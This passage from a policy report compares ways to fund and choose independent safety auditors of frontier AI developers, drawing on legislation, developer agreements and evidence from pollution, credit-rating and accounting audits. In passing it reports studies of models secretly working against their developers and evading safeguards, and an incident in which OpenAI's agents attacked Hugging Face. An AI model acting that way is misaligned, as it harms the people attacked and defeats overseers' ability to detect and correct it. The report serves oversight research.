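An administrator that assigns all the compulsory work would be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to influence audits. An auditor it passed over would lose the whole compulsory market, whereas an auditor dropped by one developer can still work for others if developers hire their own auditors. In a related warning about embedded evaluators, reported by The Straits Times, Microsoft head Satya Nadella said that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

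The pressure could come from politicians as well as from developers. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials have been sceptical of the evaluators best suited to reviewing advanced models because of those evaluators' ideological leanings. Former White House AI czar David Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An administration with that attitude could keep the audits but appoint people who would give the work to other groups.

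Kalkar and colleagues would guard against capture with published assignment rules, fixed terms for the allocation committee and recusal for members with conflicts of interest. They also suggest that the oversight body might sit outside government to protect it from political shifts. These measures would make capture slower and easier to notice. But placing the fund's administrator inside the body that licenses auditors weakens these safeguards, because an auditor that offended that body could lose both its licence and its work. Separating the two completely would cost more to run but is probably worth the money. A law could also preserve access for evaluators with philanthropic funding, who could then notice if the fund's auditors became too lenient.

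Some people object to the source of the money as well as to who controls it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the industry should pay for shared testing tools, but that only non-industry money should pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. The fund's account for shared methods fits this advice fairly well, but a reusable test can easily become the accepted definition of safety. A legislature that agreed with the Council would need to pay for standards separately from the fund.

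Pooling can also make careful companies subsidise careless ones. If two developers each pay $200,000 into the reserve and the careless one has an incident that costs $400,000 to investigate, the careful one has paid for half of the investigation. The workload bands would not fully solve this, because they measure how much auditing a model needs, not how careful its developer is. A careful developer with frequent releases might even pay more than a careless one. The administrator could bill developers for investigations of their own incidents, as British financial firms pay for their own skilled-person reviews, but this would give developers another reason to hide incidents. Even so, a compulsory pool is fairer to careful companies than a voluntary one, because careless companies can avoid paying into a voluntary pool.

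Competition law is a bigger problem for a voluntary fund. If rivals agree on what to pay auditors and which auditors qualify, they risk an antitrust complaint. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent nonprofit would help address this concern. A compulsory fund would address it better, because a public process would set the fees and developers would not need to agree on anything. Rivals could still worry about an auditor that had seen several companies' unreleased models. Kalkar and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements, controlled environments that restrict copying, and loss of the licence for any auditor that mishandles secrets.

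Compulsion may also discourage cooperation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. This can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan argues instead that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing merely for show. The pooled design supports her argument because the developer does not set the scope of the audit and so cannot narrow it. It does less to address O'Shaughnessy's concern, because a manager who resents an audit can comply with every request and still ignore the report's advice.

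The most immediate difficulty is a shortage of auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Competitive bidding and rotation would make little difference if only two organisations could do a particular audit. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and developers' employees often belong to the same professional and social circles, which neutral funding would not change.

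Strict rules on independence would further reduce the supply of auditors. A large consulting firm such as Accenture could probably expand faster than a nonprofit, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid auditors to sell advisory services to the companies they evaluate, so such a firm would have to give up some clients. METR would have to decide whether a compulsory fee paid through a pool still counted as money from AI companies.

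Supporters can reply that unstable funding is one cause of the shortage. A fund with predictable income could train new evaluators and give them a reason to stay in the field. That would take years, but a law could come into force much sooner. Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels of assurance but could not immediately meet demand at the highest. A new fund would therefore do better to begin with modest audits than to promise thorough ones that auditors could not yet carry out. It would also need to spend early on better testing methods, since researchers told NPR that test results often fail to predict how AI systems will behave in the real world.

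## Two alternatives to a dedicated fund: direct payment and outside money

Many of a pooled fund's difficulties, including delay and the risk of capture, come from putting an administrator between developers and auditors. A law could instead let developers hire and pay auditors themselves, under rules that protect the auditors' independence. Alternatively, the money could come from outside the industry, from philanthropists or taxpayers.

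### Direct payment under rules

A company listed on an American stock exchange hires and pays the accounting firm that audits its accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firm's work. Under direct payment, AI companies would hire and pay their safety auditors in the same way, and a public body would license the auditors and could revoke their licences.

One advantage of direct payment is that spending matches the number of audits needed, so a developer that releases six models in a year pays for six audits. Nobody has to estimate the workload in advance or decide what to do with a surplus, and a careful developer doesn't pay to investigate a rival's accident. Direct payment can also be quicker, because a developer can hire an auditor months before a release without waiting for an administrator to compare bids.

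The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, shows what the rules might look like. The text of 22 July 2026 still had blanks for the bill's number and committee, so it was at the very start of its passage through Congress. Developers already covered by the bill would have a year from enactment to arrange their first audits.

The bill distinguishes compliance audits from adequacy assessments. A compliance audit would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the published document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. An adequacy assessment would evaluate whether the framework itself is good enough. If a developer promised in its framework to test for dangerous cyber capabilities once a year, a compliance auditor would check that the test had happened, while someone assessing adequacy could object that yearly testing was not frequent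 enough.

A developer would need an annual compliance audit if, over the previous three years, it had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would choose and pay the auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the payment, or its size, depend on the results.

Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an IVO to assess adequacy. An Under Secretary of Commerce would write rules requiring IVOs to report their funding sources and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry, but the bill does not set the terms of the IVO's pay. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and would lose the licence if a later change compromised that independence.

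This test is awkward for a business whose customers are AI developers. Very few companies would meet the $5 billion threshold, so an IVO might earn most of its income from one or two of them. The Under Secretary would have to decide how much income from a single client is too much. A similar question arises about ordinary audit fees under the Illinois audit law, which requires financial independence.

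Unlike the administrator of a pooled fund, an IVO would have a financial reason to be accurate even when a client would prefer silence, because it could lose its licence and with it its whole business. The Under Secretary's rules would have to provide for revoking the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to have acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to make it.

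The bill weakens this incentive by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk occurred, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack by an AI model could not recover anything from the IVO that had approved the developer's safeguards, however careless the IVO had been. Some protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to enter the market, since a single claim of that size would bankrupt most evaluators. But lawsuits for carelessness are one of the few penalties that wouldn't depend on the government noticing the mistake and acting.

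The bill gives auditors a right of access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, because payment rules would not help much if the developer could still withhold evidence. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier one, which might expose a lenient auditor.

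Under the bill, developers above the lower threshold would register with the government every year and pay a fee, which would fund the register rather than audits. The penalty for not paying the fee on time would be $10,000 a day, while the penalty for failing to hire an auditor could reach $1 million a day. A moderately deep audit costs around $1 million, so skipping it would make no financial sense if the government enforced the penalty. A legislature can therefore make developers pay for audits without collecting the money itself.

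### What direct payment concedes

Direct payment leaves the developer in charge of hiring its auditor. The ban on tying pay to results covers the current contract, but neither of the bill's audit provisions stops a developer from replacing the auditor after a harsh report.

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and has a 90% chance of winning next year's contract if its report is mild. If a harsh report reduces that chance to 50%, the auditor loses $400,000 in expected income in the next year alone. The developer would still have complied with the law, because it paid this year's bill in full. Research on other kinds of audit suggests that auditors respond to such incentives.

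Licensing would limit how lenient an auditor could be, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, each applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find them adequate, but some adequate methods could be less demanding than others. If one IVO spent three weeks trying to break a model's safeguards and another spent three days, a developer in a hurry would have a reason to hire the second.

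This is a more serious problem for adequacy audits than for compliance audits. A compliance auditor compares what a developer did with what it promised, so a second auditor can often catch a false answer by looking at the same records. Whether a framework is good enough is much more a matter of judgment, so an auditor can favor its client without writing anything clearly false.

The bill would at least make the problem easier to see by having the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. Congress could do more without creating a fund by appointing each auditor for a fixed term of several years, or by requiring the Under Secretary's consent before a developer could dismiss one. Either change would reduce the developer's power over its auditor, although a long appointment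 would also give them more time to become close.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic already has a large direct-payment arrangement with Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as Anthropic intends. Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe a model during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff.

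The arrangement shows how quickly a developer can pay for more auditing if it wants to. Anthropic's expected $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, which would pay for about 430 people at AVERI's cost per person. That is comparable to the few hundred people Brundage and colleagues counted in January at specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes. The money will probably pay for fewer than 430, because it is for building capacity in general and some of it may go on computing and tools.

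Accenture expects to invest the same amount, which gives it a reason to want evaluation to become a profitable line of business. That could help its independence if it finds enough customers, because an evaluator with five clients depends less on each of them than an evaluator with one. The agreement is non-exclusive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. But Accenture also helps clients adopt AI, which gives it a reason to want them to believe that AI is safe to use. The evaluators' open letter would bar an evaluator from having other significant commercial business with frontier developers. This appears stricter than the FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests, though the bill's definitions do not explain what a financial interest is.

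Anthropic favours pooled or government money, but until that exists, it plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators. This variety has some merit because it could let outsiders compare the results. If Accenture, paid by Anthropic, and an evaluator with its own money examined the same model, a large difference between their reports would be worth investigating.

That comparison would require both evaluators to publish enough detail. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings, and said that many details of how they would operate were still being worked out.

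### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has disclosed more about its terms. Its agreements of 16 November 2026 cover four assessors with very different tasks. The table uses descriptions thezvi collected from OpenAI and the assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
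| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

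OpenAI had already described its general approach to payment in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised the post on its blog, reports that OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to whether the results are positive. In the new agreements, OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with the computing and tools for their tests. Supplying computing gives the developer some influence over the work, because an assessor with half as much computing may have to run half as many tests.

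Goodfire's work is the furthest from an audit. The company will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor training, fix undesired behaviour and improve alignment, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. An auditor that helps to fix a model may later have to judge its own repairs. thezvi also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A rule against financial interests would disqualify an assessor owned by its client, but might not cover one that hopes its client will buy it.

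Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. Apollo will publish two reports giving its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

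Separate rules cover what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. OpenAI can refuse to confirm it. It can also withhold the logs on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, though it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers might never learn that the monitoring system had been switched off.

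These terms have a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken and a developer has real secrets to protect. But OpenAI decides which information is too sensitive to share, and Apollo cannot appeal to a neutral body, such as the arbitration authority that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

OpenAI also has some control over the people involved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company can approve each member of an assessor's team. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. This would discourage employees who want to report a problem without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees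 and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally.

The company can also influence when bad news is published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers often give companies such a period, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. For an audit, the delay should probably have a fixed limit. Otherwise a developer could keep a finding private for as long as it said it was working on a fix.

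Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-like access. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left the company, recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It describes the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce may return in early 2027 for about eight weeks with broader access.

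thezvi welcomes the agreements as credible work that nobody forced OpenAI to commission, but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the job of the compliance auditor in the FRONTIER Act. A developer that both chooses the auditors and sets their questions can commission a lot of useful research without ever commissioning that audit.

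### METR and philanthropic money

METR avoids the most obvious problem with direct payment by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. If it publishes a harsh report about OpenAI, OpenAI has no payment to withhold or cancel. METR can also pay its staff between evaluations and develop tests that no developer has ordered.

METR is unpaid, but developers still control its access. In October it proposed a broad search for dangerous behaviour by a developer's models, ideally with access to code and infrastructure similar to an employee's. OpenAI agreed to a study of one training run, which it acknowledged in a footnote was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

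Developers can also control what METR publishes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI had asked for any changes. Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, which is clearer protection than METR described in June.

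Donations also cannot give investigators more time at a company. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site, and six in total after two further invitations, which is at most 18 person-days. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. More staff would have helped if OpenAI had given them access.

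A philanthropist's main contribution, then, is to remove the auditor's financial dependence on its client, though even this is open to dispute. According to The Straits Times, David Sacks and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

The reply addresses only part of the criticism. An investor in Anthropic is not an AI company or, usually, an executive of one, but would lose money if a report damaged Anthropic's share price. Ordinary employees are not executives either, and Anthropic's employees may soon have billions of dollars to give away. METR could respond more fully by publishing its donors' large holdings in AI companies, or by refusing money from anyone whose holdings exceeded a set limit.

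Even so, a donor with shares in a developer has less influence over an auditor than the developer does. The developer knows what the auditor is working on and can change the auditor's access the same week. A donor may not know about an evaluation until METR publishes it. Donors with investments in several developers also have mixed interests, since a bad report on one company may help another. The criticism justifies more disclosure, but philanthropic money is still not equivalent to a fee from the company under audit.

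Philanthropy is much harder to expand. At AVERI's cost per person, an organisation with METR's 21 to 50 staff would need $10 million to $23 million a year. Donors can support one or two organisations of that size, but enough auditors to examine every frontier developer continuously would cost far more. Donors could also stop giving at any time if they lost interest or found a more urgent cause.

Anthropic is in talks with METR about testing elements of embedded evaluation using METR's own funding. If they agree, METR's donors will pay for checks on a company that could afford to pay for them itself. This may be a good bargain for donors who care mostly about safety, but Kalkar and colleagues think the company should bear the cost.

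### Government examiners

Taxpayers could provide more money than philanthropists, and a government can also compel a developer to open its records. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government itself examine developers. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

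ARI wants government teams to test models and other examiners to inspect developers' safety practices, because the two methods catch different failures. Testers can find that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, and examiners can find that the developer never ran the test. The examiners would resemble the Federal Reserve's permanent supervisors at the largest American banks.

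The plan has three phases, and private auditors could begin work in a field, such as cyber risk, only after a government official certified that the field had enough qualified IVOs.

| Phase | Who examines compliance in each field | Who chooses the private auditor |
|---|---|---|
| One | The government | There is none |
| Two | The government and one IVO | The developer |
| Three | Two IVOs, with the government still doing a share of all examinations | The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other |

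In the third phase, two auditors would assess each developer, one that the developer chose and one that it did not. Any marked difference between their assessments would prompt a review, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Over several years, the regulator could also see whether the auditors that developers chose were consistently more lenient. With two auditors examining each of five fields of risk, a developer would need ten examinations per cycle, which would total $10 million if each cost $1 million.

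ARI would not let private auditors decide in any phase whether a safety framework is adequate. It regards compliance as a technical question that the government can delegate, but thinks adequacy involves public policy. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO hired by the developer would judge adequacy. ARI has the stronger argument, because an auditor's leniency is hardest to detect in judgments of adequacy. The bill's supporters could reply that the Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks and see every IVO report. That would give the government a large say in what counts as adequate, but it would still depend on the developer's auditor to find most of the problems.

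The two proposals also differ on liability. ARI would give IVOs limited protection while government examiners worked beside them, and reduce it once the public relied mainly on the IVOs. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs broad immunity from the start, even though it does not require a government examiner to repeat their work.

If IVOs did join, developers would pay them for examinations through a fund that the regulator runs. Unlike in the pool that Kalkar and colleagues propose, developers would still choose some of the auditors. The fund would be useful mostly for supervision, because a developer could not delay payment to punish an auditor, and the regulator would know how much each IVO earned from each client.

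The regulator would need that information to enforce a cap on the share of an IVO's revenue from any one developer. With a 25% cap, an IVO that did no other work would need at least four developers as clients. If the law covered only five, every such IVO would have to work for nearly all of them, and a developer could complain that its auditor knew too much about its rivals. ARI says the cap should depend on the size of the market, which probably means a loose cap at first. The plan would also require IVOs and government teams to rotate, and would restrict examiners from taking jobs at the companies they had examined.

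Government examiners also have a problem of independence. ARI itself complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Examiners who work for the same government could come under pressure to favour one company or find fault with another. ARI proposes writing the criteria into law and having emergency orders to halt a model lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. These limits would restrain the government's use of a finding more than they would protect the examiners who make it.

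Funding is the least developed part of the plan. ARI says that the examiners need "dedicated funding and hiring authority" but does not say where the funding would come from. If Congress approved the funding each year, it could cut the budget after the examiners upset a powerful developer, or to save money. The Federal Reserve, whose supervisors are the plan's model, does not have this problem because it pays its own expenses without yearly appropriations.

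Public money would also have limits even in a well-funded year. ARI expects the government to keep up its expertise but doubts that it could continuously examine every developer in every field as their number grew. That is its main reason for bringing in IVOs, whose fees developers would pay. Congress could protect government examiners from yearly budget fights by charging developers for government examinations too, but then the money would no longer come from outside the industry.

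## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Supporters of a pooled fund and of direct payment agree that an auditor's fee should not depend on its findings, but they disagree about whether a developer should be allowed to choose its auditor and later replace it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits of AI agents by who controls the auditor. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same managers, and then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, which is how most outside audits of algorithms work today. In the highest grade, someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, who also has enforceable rights of access. A legislature that can't adopt all three of these protections needs to know which one matters most.

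### How clients bias honest auditors

A client can get a favourable report without anybody lying. For example, three honest auditors might all find that a model's safeguards stop 97 out of 100 attacks, but one considers 95 good enough while the others require 98 and 99. A developer that knows their records will hire the auditor that accepts 95. Over several years, that auditor will win more contracts and train more staff, and its standard may become the normal one. A ban on tying fees to results doesn't prevent this, because each auditor's fee would be the same whatever it found.

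Auditors also have to decide where to look and when to stop. An auditor who hopes to keep a client may accept an explanation it would have questioned from another company, and may sincerely find it convincing. Familiarity has a similar effect. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before.

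### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, under rules that look strict on paper. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Gujarat thus combined compulsory rotation with the model the FRONTIER Act proposes for AI, in which companies pay licensed auditors directly.

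Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly selected 233 for a reformed one, which ran for two years. They made four changes for the selected plants:

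- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

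Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

| Plants | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
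|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors were apparently inventing numbers that were low enough to pass but not suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks showed. The reforms reduced this gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the reformed plants than at the others, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement.

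About six months after the last audit visits, the reformed plants were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). The improvement was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants influenced the average, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reasons, however, to think those readings were genuine.

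The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported accurately. When the regulator acted on a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% of the time when it acted on a reading less than one and a half times the limit.

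### What the experiment leaves open

Advocates of a pooled fund cite this trial, but it does not show how much the pool contributed. The researchers introduced the reforms as a package and judged their sample too small to test each part separately. Two comparisons suggest that other parts mattered. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors also reported more accurately at ordinary plants if a back-checker had recently visited one of their clients in that group. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

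Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Even with a central pool, plants that could still choose their auditors could shop for a lenient one. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings, or pass some of the money back to the plant. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, and it suggests that a pool alone would do little.

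The trial also did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the pool's money for the study and no plant had to contribute, although Raji and colleagues describe the pool as government-distributed money. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reforms cost a total of about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but warned that both figures rested on strong assumptions. Two years was also too short to show whether back-checkers would eventually collude with auditors.

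### Who pays for a credit rating?

Credit ratings let researchers test the effect of who pays on its own, because rating agencies changed whom they charged. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched.

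While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P larger fees or had lower credit quality, where Jiang and colleagues expected the conflict of interest to be greatest. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

A higher rating could still be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, points out that contracting with an issuer should help an agency obtain information the issuer has not published. He found that agencies charging issuers became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner, relative to agencies charging investors. He therefore interprets the higher ratings as better informed.

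Defaults are a better test of accuracy than the level of ratings, so Bonsall's result deserves more weight in judging whether the ratings became useful. But it does not rule out bias, because an agency that learns more from its clients could still favour the most profitable ones. His data also concern ordinary corporate bonds, which were much simpler than the bundles of loans that agencies misjudged before 2008. Duflo and colleagues cite research on debt bundles at a single agency, which found that an internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the business-minded team that issued the ratings.

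Reputation may limit the bias without eliminating it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out the usual argument that rating agencies depend too heavily on investors' trust to risk it for a single fee, but cites several studies in which the business model affected average ratings anyway. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, is more optimistic about reputation and argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than the source of payment did. If so, a law requiring developers to obtain an audit could itself increase demand for lenient auditors, because some developers would want only the certificate.

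Having another party pay for an audit introduces that party's interests. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) gives preliminary evidence that investor-paid analysts may favour their clients' positions. An investor who already owns a bond wants it to have a good rating. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably scrutinise the rating. Insurers, whom Brundage and colleagues consider promising payers for AI audits, call for the same caution. An insurer wants to know the true risk, but it could also use a harsh report to justify a higher premium.

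### Accountants and their fees

In financial auditing, a client can influence its auditor with the prospect of future payments. Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client is a common explanation for accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Causholli and colleagues, which found that accountants did lower-quality audits for clients that were willing to buy other services from them in future. A rule covering only the current audit fee would not address this incentive.

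The effect is not universal. In another study in the same survey, opportunities to sell other services did not reduce the quality of the independent expert reports that accountants wrote for takeover targets. Inspection by a regulator seems to improve audits even when clients pay for them. Accountants whom the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could inspect did better audits than those it could not inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. This doesn't show whether the threat of lawsuits would work as well.

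AI auditors would find it harder than accountants to avoid depending on one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. There are so few frontier developers to audit that an AI auditor could probably stay below that limit only by taking on other work.

### Two intermediate designs

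In the Financial Conduct Authority's "skilled person" reviews, the firm under review pays, but the authority may appoint the reviewer. When it does, the firm cannot pick a lenient reviewer, and no pooled fund is needed. The reviewer might still hope to win other work from the firm, so a cautious regulator would restrict that work for some years.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar reviews for AI, but a law would have to define what triggers one. A review that follows a warning sign cannot replace routine checks before a release, but a regulator could appoint auditors for routine audits too. It would also need to set a minimum fee, because Gujarat's auditors had been charging less than it cost to do a real audit.

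The Health Effects Institute, which the US government and vehicle makers fund jointly, protects its air pollution research by having its Research Committee and Review Committee evaluate projects independently of each other and of the sponsors. If one committee is too generous to a study, the other may notice.

The skilled-person model suits audits better because it deals with a single company and its confidential records, but a second committee would be worth copying. A regulator could appoint the auditor, make the developer pay a fixed fee and have a separate panel recheck some of the findings. That would reproduce most of the Gujarat reforms without a levy. Kalkar and colleagues describe how both organisations are funded but do not measure whether these arrangements make the organisations' findings more accurate, so the case for this combination rests mainly on the evidence from Gujarat.

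### How far the evidence applies to AI

The bias probably carries over to AI audits, though the remedies are harder to transfer. The bias has appeared in pollution audits, bond ratings and accounting, and AI developers have at least as much to gain from a favourable report.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and more firms wanted to join the scheme than it needed. If only two organisations can audit a frontier model, random assignment still stops the developer from choosing, but the regulator would find it hard to strike off either one. Scarcity also helps, because an auditor with a waiting list has less reason to please any one client. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that reputation can work better in concentrated markets, but add that American experience shows it is not enough without oversight. They also suggest assignments longer than a year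 where auditors need time to understand a client, as they would with a frontier developer.

Back-checks are harder to copy. Two laboratories can measure the same pollutant in the same chimney, but Brundage and colleagues report that there are not yet any agreed criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. Back-checkers could test findings about compliance, or about whether a particular attack gets past a safeguard, much as they would test a pollution reading. Judging whether safeguards are adequate is more like rating a bond's credit, except that a bond eventually defaults or pays out, while weak safeguards may never cause a disaster. If a regulator paid bonuses for accuracy on such judgments, it might reward auditors for agreeing with whoever checked them.

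The biggest difference between auditing plants in Gujarat and auditing AI developers is access. The plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have run more cleanly that day, but the auditors could still take their own samples. An AI developer controls the model, the computers and the records. Evaluators already fear losing access, and Bonsall's result raises the worry that clients share more with auditors they have hired. If so, an auditor assigned by a fund might be more honest but less well informed. Auditors paid from a pooled fund therefore need legal rights of access even more than auditors paid directly by the developer.

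The Gujarat evidence also suggests that honest audit reports change behaviour mostly where unfavourable findings lead to penalties. If a regulator did not act on AI audits, a fund might make the reports more accurate without making the models safer.

Finally, an auditor that relies on the same technology as its client is not fully independent, whoever appoints and pays it. *Who Audits Whom* points out that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks may miss the same faults. If the developer's checks and the auditor's checks each miss 10% of faults, 1% will get past both when the misses are independent, and 5.5% when the misses have a correlation of 0.5. This risk also affects human auditors, who already delegate some of their analysis to AI.

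### A trial that could settle it

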